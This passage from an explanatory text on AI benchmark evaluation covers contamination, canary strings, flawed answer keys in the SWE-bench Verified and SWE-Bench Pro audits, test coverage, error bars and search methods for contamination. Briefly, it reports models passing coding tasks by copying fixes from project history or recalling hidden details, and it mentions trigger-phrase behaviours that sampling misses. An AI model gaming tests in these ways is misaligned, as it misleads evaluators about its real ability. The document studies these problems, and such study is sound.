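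The team found a similar contrast with research papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers' abstracts, Llama 3.1 405B scored 48.1 percent for papers from before its cutoff and 42.9 percent for later ones. The team also had a model write multi-step questions from theorems in 26 months of maths and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on the questions from papers published after their cutoffs.

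Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewriting changes a text so much that models no longer recall it. If so, altered items are an easy defence against word-for-word memory. But the two kinds of question also test different things. Knowing a paper's abstract directly helps a model fill in a missing word, but it may help little with a calculation of more than five steps. Rewriting also didn't eliminate GPT-4o-mini's drop on multiple-choice questions about news events. It reduced the drop from 7.6 to 5.0 points, as one would expect if the model remembered some of the events themselves. Zhang and colleagues don't treat the absence of a drop as proof that a model is uncontaminated.

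Rewriting can also make a problem easier or harder, or introduce an error. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to choose the alterations before scoring and to report results for both the original and altered items with confidence intervals. A difference larger than chance would explain is then evidence of distributional contamination, though not proof.

A generator is a program that produces new items on demand, along with their answers. A simple one might fill in a, b and c in "Mia buys a boxes of b pencils and then c more pencils. How many does she have?" If each can be any whole number from 2 to 99, there are 941,192 versions. Truong and colleagues point out that such items are new to the model at each test, so it matters less whether the provider logged the last batch. The method suits tasks whose answers a program can compute, which excludes most questions of law or medical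 judgment.

Every version of the pencil problem has the solution ab + c. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the generator so that others can make fresh items, and they list this as a remedy for distributional contamination. This seems to overstate the benefit, because a developer could use the published program to produce a million training examples. The test items would then have new numbers but follow a pattern that appeared throughout the training data. Publishing the generator helps outsiders check the test, but it works against contamination only if developers don't train on the generator's output.

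There is little evidence on how long such tests last. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between the 14 benchmarks built from templates and the other 46 in their sample. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also recent. Using a model to write questions from documents allows more variety but discards more material. Zhang and colleagues started with 20,277 papers, of which about one in 18 yielded suitable questions. Human checkers then rejected 47 of the 1,690 questions.

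### Storing, publishing and retiring items

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi et al., 2023) advises against publishing test items in a form that crawlers can read. An evaluator can instead publish the items in an encrypted archive and print the password on the download page. Researchers can open the archive easily, while an ordinary crawler collects only a scrambled file. This prevents accidental collection, but anyone who unlocks the archive can still repost the items or train on them.

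A canary string is a long random marker, unique to one benchmark, that the evaluator puts in every file along with a request not to train on the file. Developers can search their corpus for the marker and discard each document that contains it. This works only if developers run the search and the marker stays with the questions. Someone who copies a few questions into a forum post will probably leave the marker out, and so will most people who translate or paraphrase them.

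Evaluators can also use the marker to detect exposure, by asking the model to complete it. If the model has to supply the last eight characters and they are random hexadecimal digits, a guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right, so a correct completion is strong evidence that the marker was in the training data. The questions may still have been absent, because web pages about a benchmark sometimes quote its marker. A failed completion is only weak evidence that the marker was absent, since models don't memorize most of their training data.

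These precautions address only direct contamination. One of Angulo and colleagues' sample disclosure records, for a genomics test, lists a canary string and unpublished answers as controls on direct contamination. It marks derivative contamination as uncontrolled because the items come from case reports that search engines have indexed.

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to set criteria for revising or retiring a test when they design it. These can be based on scores, as when Vals AI stopped running LiveCodeBench, or on a date for each item. For example, an evaluator might drop a question from comparisons once any of the models has a training cutoff later than the day the question was first published or sent to a commercial provider. The evaluator can then publish retired questions with their answers, so that outsiders can look for errors that went unnoticed while the questions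 were secret. Scores from before publication remain usable, but newer models' scores on the same questions can't be compared with them.

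## Writing and checking the answer key

A test question with a wrong reference answer is useless, even if no model has seen the question before. Pretraining doesn't require anyone to decide which answers are correct, but testing does, so it brings back the work of labelling. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company screened one coding benchmark. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500, which is about ten reviews for every problem kept.

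As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the marks they lose. Suppose 10 percent of the reference answers are wrong, and a model loses the mark whenever it answers one of those questions correctly. A model that is right half the time scores 45 percent, and errors in the key account for 5 of the 55 points it loses. A model that is right 98 percent of the time scores about 88 percent, and those errors account for nearly 10 of the 12 points it loses.

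### Where reference answers come from

| Source | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Experts write or judge the answers | Experts disagree, and make mistakes on hard questions |
| A program computes or checks them | One bug affects many items, or the check rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Another model grades the outputs | Error rates differ between graders and are unknown until someone measures them |
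| Public records supply them | People made the records for another purpose, so they may not fit the question |

Expert labels are the usual standard for the other three, but they are noisy too. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents, mixed with 47 that people had written and the projects had already adopted. The maintainers didn't know which were which, and they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes. They lacked the automated tools they normally use, which may explain some of the rejections.

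When a program computes the answer key, one mistake in the program can produce many wrong answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a set of tax problems with program-generated answers. Under the instructions, one line of the calculation could not fall below zero, but the program left this rule out. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Even when the key is correct, a grader can mark a right answer wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00".

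Evaluators use models as graders when answers vary too much for exact matching. A grading model can compare an output with a reference answer, in which case errors in the key can make its grades wrong, or it can judge without one and rely on its own knowledge. Reliability varies widely between models. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two models the same prompt and asked whether the tests for coding tasks were too strict. Of 94 tasks that people had judged fair, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4 percent. Measuring those rates required human labels, so model graders reduce the need for experts but don't remove it.

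### SWE-bench

Public records seem to be the easiest source of answers, because somebody has already done the work. The best-studied example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 Python projects. It kept those that a project had adopted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. It then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

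The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the task if its own fix passes the tests that used to fail and doesn't break the ones that used to pass. The best model in 2023 solved 1.96 percent of the tasks.

A developer who fixes a bug writes tests to confirm that particular fix, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. In one task, a user had reported that a function ignored its "copy" option. The test required a deprecation warning with exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model was not given. In OpenAI's 2024 screening, reviewers flagged 61.1 percent of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions. Three reviewers checked each problem, and OpenAI dropped the 68.3 percent in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. It released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved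 33.2 percent of those 500, compared with 16 percent of the original set.

Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, reasoning that project maintainers had vetted every fix and three reviewers had checked every problem. The true figure turned out to be higher. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

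They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 | The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so solutions without it crash |
| Wide tests, which check for things the task never mentions | 18.8% | 26 | The original fix resolved three issues, and the task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three |
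| Other | 5.1% | 7 | |

Careful screening can leave this many flawed problems when most of the candidates are flawed. Suppose 600 of 1,000 candidates are flawed, and reviewers discard 90 percent of the flawed ones and 20 percent of the sound ones. That leaves 60 flawed problems and 320 sound ones, so about 16 percent of the finished benchmark is flawed.

The actual figure for Verified is also about 16 percent, since 59.4 percent of the 138 audited problems is 82, out of 500 in total. If an honest solver fails all 82, it can solve at most 418 problems, or 83.6 percent. The 362 problems outside the audit probably don't lower this limit much, because o3 could solve them reliably. But *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the top score had reached 97 percent by September 2026. A model with that score passed 485 problems, including at least 67 of the 82.

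Some of those passes may be legitimate, because a model can sometimes guess the expected name from conventions in the surrounding code. Others probably come from memory, since every model OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Either way, gains above 84 percent mostly measure how well models match unstated requirements. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

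### SWE-Bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent these faults. They also took tasks from project histories, but they had people add a list of requirements to each task and, where relevant, the names of the functions the tests would call. These people also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The public part of the benchmark contains 731 tasks.

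The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude. The most common fault was tests that checked too little. In one task, users had to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the project had confused "is not one of" with "is one of". The project later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the original tests, so a correct solution would fail.

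OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the 731. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation after five months.

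By then, the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of tasks were broken and a broken task were always impossible, no model could have scored more than 70 percent. But "broken" covers opposite faults. A test that is too strict rejects correct work and lowers scores, while a test that is too lax accepts incomplete work and raises them. OpenAI reported how often each review found lax tests, which allows a rough calculation:

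| | AI agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks with lax tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks | 170 | 180 |
| Score from passing every sound or lax task | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Further passes needed to reach 80.3% | 26 | 36 |

Lax tests therefore explain part of the gap. A model that scored 80.3 percent must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with other faults, by guessing the unstated detail, remembering it or finding it somewhere. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro in June because some models copied the fix from the project's history.

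The audit may have undercounted lax tests. The filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, and a lax test produces few failures. The engineers also looked only at the 286 tasks the filter flagged, so any fault in the other 445 went uncounted.

Researchers have since measured both kinds of error on Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests, including some designed to catch plausible but wrong fixes. These rejected about a fifth of the fixes that had passed, and the top score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests that their two judges had flagged as too strict. Of 2,186 fixes that had failed, 61 percent then passed, which would raise the scores of the top 30 entries by up to 12 percentage points.

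That second figure is an upper limit. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of failed fixes also passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed fixes for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one issue. That sample is small, and a maintainer's review is stricter than a loosened test. Still, the two errors can largely cancel in a total score while many individual verdicts are wrong. They also don't cancel equally for every model. The leader fell to fifth place under the stricter tests, and 28 of the top 30 entries would change rank under the looser ones.

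### Answer keys outside programming

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. All 99 were text questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may not apply to the whole exam.

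In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys of 612 exam questions, most of which the models under test had disagreed on or got wrong. Claude answered each question before judging the key. When it disputed a key, a second reviewer tried to defend the published answer, and the complaint was upheld only if that defence failed. Of 136 complaints, 125 were upheld. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. No clinician had yet confirmed the verdicts.

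Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used the same kind of tool on a much larger scale. Their auditing model found major faults in 25.7 percent of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 13.2 percent in maths and 14.1 percent in coding, but 41.5 percent in medicine and 42.2 percent in safety, where a correct answer is harder to define. These figures are rough, because on three benchmarks with lists of known faults, only 41 to 58 percent of an earlier version's findings clearly matched the lists, although the lists were not always complete.

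### A checking procedure

An evaluator can start by having people who haven't seen the key solve each question, using only what the model will receive. If they disagree with the key or each other, the question or the answer needs work. The question's author should also write out a full solution. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of maths problems, required this, and in several cases it exposed a mistake. To test an automatic check, the solvers can write two different correct solutions and one that is plausible but wrong. The check is too strict if it rejects either correct solution, and too lax if it accepts the wrong one.

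After running several strong models, the evaluator should review the items that all or nearly all of them failed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for a high-school statistics exam and found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions. Agreement on a "wrong" answer is an especially useful clue that the key is at fault. The medical audit included 94 questions on which no model matched the key and at least eight of the twelve chose the same alternative, and the complaint against the key was upheld for 59 of them. An expert still has to decide whether the key is wrong, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

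Reviewing only failures would bias the result, because nearly every correction would raise scores. The evaluator also needs to check a random sample of passes and every pass that looks suspicious, such as one that depends on a detail missing from the question. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it.

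Models can do much of the first round of checking cheaply. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. Repairs need more care. When three models rewrote faulty questions in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), an automatic checker found new flaws in 56 to 68 percent of the revised questions.

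The evaluator should then rescore every model and publish the verdict on each item alongside the old and new scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for publishing its audit findings without the task-by-task labels, which other developers would need to rescore their own models on the sound tasks.

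## Deciding which situations the test should cover

Even with a sound answer key, a test result applies only to situations like the ones tested. Engineers therefore usually write down a product's conditions of use (the tasks, inputs and surroundings in which people will rely on it) and sample test cases from them. For an aircraft, these might be a range of altitudes and cruising speeds, and the permitted weather. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses this example to explain why the method suits physical systems. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly within those limits, so a plane that handles well at 3,000 and 4,000 metres will almost certainly handle well at 3,500. Engineers also know the main exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound.

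### Conditions of use

Machine-learning systems often lack that smoothness. A tiny change in the input can change the output sharply, and bad outputs can occur anywhere in the range of conditions, not only at its edges. The Department of Defense concludes that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components", because testers can't safely infer how a system will behave between the cases they tried, let alone in new conditions. Developers also keep retraining these systems, so a test result may apply to a version no longer in use.

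The department advises, among other things, measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A random sample from the conditions of use gives the average. Testers have to search for the worst cases, using the result of each trial to choose the next input. The two kinds of result don't belong in the same pass rate, because testers looking for failures will find them more often than users do.

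The guidebook also tells testers to check whether the training data cover the conditions of use, and department policy requires someone to approve both data and models for a "specific intended use". That works for a system with one stated job, but the department notes that people often use generative AI models for things their developers never explicitly trained them to do. ChatGPT's developers, for example, were somewhat surprised that it could write programs. Testers may therefore have to find out which other tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does the stated one. The department calls this kind of testing "still in its infancy" and leaves most of it to later editions.

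A single use can involve more combinations of conditions than a test can cover. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' letters, which come in 5 languages, from 20 specialties, at 4 typical lengths and in 3 levels of scan quality. That makes 1,200 combinations, so a test of 300 letters misses at least three quarters of them. If the same model has a thousand uses of similar complexity, there are 1.2 million combinations, and nobody will have listed most of those uses before release.

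The overall score also depends on how often each condition occurs. If the model summarises 99 percent of clean scans correctly and 80 percent of poor ones, its pass rate is about 98 percent at a hospital where 5 percent of scans are poor, and about 93 percent where 30 percent are. A developer who sells to both hospitals can't give one pass rate that is correct for both. Reporting the two conditions separately is more useful, because each hospital can then calculate its pass rate from its own share of poor scans.

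Rare but important conditions need separate treatment. The department gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be right 99.99999 percent of the time but would be useless. A tester can include more rare cases than a random sample would contain, then weight the results by the true frequency of each condition when calculating the average.

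### Test images that are "unlike the training data"

Testers have traditionally also checked how well a model performs on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers call such inputs "out of distribution". The term is relative to a particular training set, so it has no clear meaning when the training set is unknown. If the training set may contain nearly everything on the web, it is also hard to find an input that is certainly out of distribution.

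The best-known example involves ImageNet, whose training images are mostly photographs. Researchers built ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same kinds of object, to test whether models trained on the photographs could recognise the drawings. The models mostly did badly. CLIP is a later model that learns to match images with captions from the web and can classify an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". It did far better on the sketches, which many researchers took as a sign that it could generalise to unfamiliar kinds of image.

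However, the web contains many sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train an open version of CLIP. It contained near duplicates of 3.1 percent of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's own training set contained near duplicates of 0.04 percent of them. CLIP correctly classified 35 percent of the sketches with no close match in LAION-400M and up to 69 percent of those with a duplicate. This correlation doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, partly because models tend to do better on subjects that are common in their training data.

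The team therefore removed the test-like images and retrained the model. For each sketch in the test, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch, so that the web images were no closer to the test than ImageNet was. This removed about 8.3 million of the 201 million images, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14 percent, so test-like images explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

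That result looked like good evidence of generalisation, but the team acknowledged a gap in the deletion. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left many sketches of cats, chairs and aeroplanes, from which the model could still learn what drawings look like.

A second experiment by several of the same researchers closed this gap. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 random web images as natural, ambiguous or "renditions", which include sketches, paintings and clip art. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, which then sorted a version of LAION without duplicates. The classifiers showed that at least 6.4 percent of the images left after a similar deletion in the 2023 study, aimed at six tests at once, were renditions. The team then trained CLIP from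 scratch on 57 million natural images, and on two other sets of the same size. They also cleaned the tests, several of which contained images of the wrong kind:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random images from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

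Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them and none of its accuracy on natural images. The first set also lacked the many ambiguous images that a random sample contains, and their absence might have explained the drop. But the middle row shows that adding renditions alone was enough to restore the score. The ratio between the filtered and random sets stayed roughly constant from 4 million to 57 million images, so the team expects the same at larger scales. Nobody can check this for a model whose training images are secret.

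The 2024 paper separates two kinds of overlap. In sample contamination, the training data contain copies or close relatives of particular test images. In domain contamination, they contain other images of the same general kind. Removing the copies and close relatives had little effect on CLIP's performance, but removing all images of the same kind had a large effect. Domain contamination isn't necessarily a fault, any more than a pupil's practice on similar problems is. But if a model has trained on sketches, a good score on sketches isn't evidence that it will cope with a kind of image that is new to it.

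However, later work suggests that a varied training set does help with new kinds of image. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that models trained on many kinds of image, but not the kind in the test, did better than models trained mostly on natural images. Some models also did as well or better when their training data included only some of the object classes from the test's kind of image. So CLIP can generalise to an unseen style to some extent, but its scores on the old sketch tests don't measure this ability.

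These experiments needed a public corpus and enough computing power to retrain the model several times. An outside tester usually has neither, so can't establish that a test is out of distribution. It is safer to say exactly what is different about the test items, for example that they come from hospitals that supplied none of the known training data, or were recorded after the training cutoff.

### Medical slides and rain gauges

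Knowing the source of every item makes such statements possible in medicine. Several models answer questions about scanned slides of tissue. Most of their public training sets and tests draw on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public repository that gives each slide a barcode identifying it, the patient, and the hospital or other site it came from. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used these barcodes to compare eight training sets with four tests in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*.

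The WSI-Bench training set included 92.3 percent of the patients in one widely used test, all the patients in another, and 83.1 percent of those in WSI-Bench's own test set. The developers of the WSI-VQA dataset kept patients separate, but every site in their test also appeared in their training data. Shared sites matter because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. A simple classifier could identify a slide's source site from the numerical summaries that two image encoders produced, with average scores of 0.955 and 0.980, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could therefore learn that slides from one site usually show a certain cancer, much as an X-ray model can learn to recognise a scanner.

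Zhang and colleagues also ran one model on a test that mixed patients from its training data with new patients. In four comparisons, it scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on the patients from its training data. The effect of this overlap on scores is still uncertain, because the largest gap, 7.5 points, rests on only 14 questions about new patients and has a standard error of about 14 points. The four comparisons also aren't independent, since one group of patients contains another.

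The audit covers only the question-and-answer data from post-training. Developers generally don't disclose the images used to pretrain the encoders, so the true overlap may be larger. A follow-up, *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), introduces a dataset called CleanSlide whose training and test portions share no patients or source sites. For models that others have already trained, the paper recommends two collections from outside TCGA that share no patients or sites with the audited training sets. A hospital planning to buy such a model needs this kind of test because its own slides will come from a site that isn't in the model's training data.

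Forecasting models have a similar problem. A time-series foundation model learns from many series of measurements, such as electricity use or rainfall, and forecasts series it was not fitted to. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unknowingly included three datasets that some of the tested models had been pretrained on. In another case, researchers tested several models on an electricity dataset that all of them had been pretrained on.

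The effect of such overlap varies. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which introduced a forecasting benchmark, compared the model Moirai with a version retrained without any of the benchmark's data. The original, which had been trained on related data, did better on most of the affected datasets, especially when forecasting further ahead. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found no such advantage for another model, Chronos. They matched 299 of 300 stretches of American rain-gauge records, day by day, to Chronos's published training files, then compared the model's forecasts for these gauges with its forecasts for neighbouring gauges outside the training data over the same years.

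Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on, because their rainfall was harder to predict. Five models that had apparently seen neither group also did worse on those gauges. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that any advantage from exposure was at most about 5 percent of the loss. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5 percent or more, so a small one remains possible.

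One likely reason is that Chronos's training included each day of these records only about once in unmixed form. When the team added exact copies of records to further training, models needed 8 to 80 exposures to fit those records measurably better than unseen ones, except for Moirai, which did not do so even after 320. Moirai's advantage in *GIFT-Eval* may therefore come from learning the datasets' general patterns instead of memorising particular stretches, which would resemble what happened with CLIP and sketches.

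Testing on newer records would not have settled the question, because new data removed the exposure but also changed the conditions of the test. Chronos's loss on rainfall from June 2024 onwards was about 8 percent lower than on older records from the same group of stations, although it can't have trained on the new ones. The two periods could also be partly told apart from the raw rainfall, without using a model.

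### How many items a test needs

Once a tester has chosen the conditions, the number of items determines how precise the result can be. The standard error of a pass rate p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n), the same formula as for the X-ray classifier's error rate, and a 95 percent confidence interval is about p ± 1.96 standard errors. If a model passes 270 of 300 items, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points and the interval runs from about 87 to 93 percent.

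The formula assumes that the items are a random sample from some population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating a benchmark's questions as draws from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. This is reasonable for comparing two models on the same benchmark. But benchmark questions are chosen, often because they are difficult or because they are easy to mark, so the imaginary population may be very different from the requests that users send, and the interval doesn't account for this difference.

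Items also have to be independent, and many tests contain groups of related ones. Suppose the 300 questions are ten questions about each of 30 letters. If the model misreads a letter, it may get several of the ten wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for each pair of items in the same group:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p))

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model passes item i and 0 if it fails, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items from the same group. If results within a group are unrelated, the extra terms roughly cancel. If the items in a group always pass or fail together, the 300 questions give an estimate only as precise as 30 independent questions would, and the standard error rises from 1.7 to 5.5 points. If results for questions on the same letter have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 3.3 points.

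The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for one model when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. For a maths test that repeats the same problems in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Neighbouring rain gauges also need to be grouped because they record the same storms. When Yang and colleagues did this, their upper limit on the advantage from exposure rose from 4.8–5.2 percent to 5.2–5.7 percent, depending on the size of the model.

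Repeated answers to one question also form a group, according to *evalci* (2026), a description of software for these calculations, so asking 300 questions ten times each doesn't give 3,000 independent trials. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across the questions. Asking each question ten times instead of once then reduces the variance of the score by 60 percent. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest depends on which questions are in the test.

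The standard-error formula fails completely when a model makes no mistakes, because it then gives an error of zero. A different calculation works for this case. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 independent trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For a service that handles 10 million similar requests a day, that allows up to 100,000 failures a day. If the 300 trials are ten questions on each of 30 letters, and questions on the same letter pass or fail together, the bound rises to about 10 percent because there are only 30 independent trials.

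To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million independent trials without a single failure. At a minute per output, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to check them. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. Automatic grading is faster, but a grader that wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 outputs would produce 300 false alarms in 3 million trials, and people would have to check them all. A grader that misses real failures would make the bound wrong.

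Testers need separate trials for each condition whose failure rate they want to bound. If the hospital divides 300 failure-free letters equally among ten specialties, the bound for that mix of letters as a whole is 1 percent, but the bound for any one specialty is about 10 percent. To get a 1 percent bound for each of the 1,200 combinations, it would need 360,000 letters, all summarised correctly. Most testers will have to choose a few conditions where failure would do the most harm and accept looser bounds for the rest.

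The bound holds only for the population the tester sampled. Three million failure-free summaries of English letters don't limit the failure rate for Welsh letters, or for letters written to mislead the model. A behaviour tied to a trigger phrase won't appear if the phrase never occurs in the sampled letters. The population can also change after release, as users find new tasks and the hospital changes its forms. The Department of Defense therefore recommends monitoring systems in use and comparing recent inputs with those in the training and test data. An outside tester can't compare recent letters with a secret training corpus, but the hospital can compare them with the letters in its own test and check a fresh random sample of real letters each month.

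## Searching the training data for the test items

A search of the training corpus for test items usually starts with quick methods and moves to slower ones. Software cleans the text and searches for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and a person or another model reads the matches and decides which ones count. The evaluator sets a threshold at each step, and a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more copies.

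### Shared wording

Normalising the text means converting it to lower case, dropping punctuation and collapsing spaces, so that a copy of a test item still matches if it is formatted differently. Dropping every punctuation mark can go too far, because it turns 3.5 into 35.

The software then cuts each test item into overlapping runs of n words, called n-grams, and looks for them in the corpus, using a search index for speed. An invented example is "A ferry carries 40 cars on each trip and makes 6 trips a day. How many cars does it carry in 5 days?" This item has 23 words, so it contains 11 runs of 13 words, all of which appear in a verbatim copy. But the twelfth word, "trips", is in all 11 runs, so a copy that says "6 crossings a day" has no match. With runs of eight words, the item has 16 runs, and eight of them still match the altered copy.

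Shorter runs also match more text that has nothing to do with the test. "Which of the following statements is true about the" is nine words long and appears in many exams, so an eight-word rule would flag them all. Longer runs avoid this but can't match short items. MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' Python exercises, includes "Write a function to sort a dictionary by value". That is nine words, so a 13-word rule that searches for the question alone would miss even an exact copy.

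Substring matching works the same way with characters, for example by flagging any document that shares 50 consecutive characters with a test item. It suits code and languages written without spaces, but it misses reworded copies just as easily.

### Similar meaning

To find reworded copies, evaluators use embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

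cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The evaluator embeds every test item and every passage of the corpus, then takes the passages closest to each item as candidates. Many candidates will share only a topic with the item. If the item is about a ferry, a question about the ferry's ticket prices may score higher than a question on another subject that needs the same calculation. Somebody therefore has to read each pair and decide whether the two pose the same problem.

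Here is what one would expect each method to do with five versions of the ferry problem:

| Training document | Longest shared run | 13-word search | Embedding search | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy without punctuation | 23 words | Finds it | Finds it | Duplicate |
| Copy with "crossings" for the second "trips" | 11 words | Misses it | Finds it | Duplicate |
| "A boat takes 40 vehicles per crossing and crosses six times daily. How many vehicles is that over five days?" | 2 words | Misses it | Probably finds it | Duplicate |
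| "Eine Fähre befördert 40 Autos pro Fahrt und fährt sechsmal am Tag. Wie viele Autos befördert sie in 5 Tagen?" | 2 words ("in 5") | Misses it | Finds it if the embedding model handles German well | Duplicate |
| "A bakery bakes 30 loaves at a time, 8 times a day. How many loaves does it bake in 7 days?" | 4 words | Misses it | Uncertain | Depends on the definition |

The bakery problem shares a longer run of words with the original than the paraphrase does, so lowering the word threshold would be a poor way to catch paraphrases.

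Translated test items are worth searching for because training on them can raise scores in the original language. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small models on English training questions plus Arabic translations of the test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, then tested them in English. As the share of translated test questions included in training rose from none to all, accuracy rose from 57.7 to 69.0 percent for Mistral, 33.2 to 43.1 for Llama, 55.3 to 58.1 for Qwen and 22.0 to 28.4 for Gemma. Some of the gain may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions, because the models that saw more translations also had more training data. Gemma also started below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the relevant passage, and Mistral's score collapsed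 when all the translated questions were included.

### What developers do

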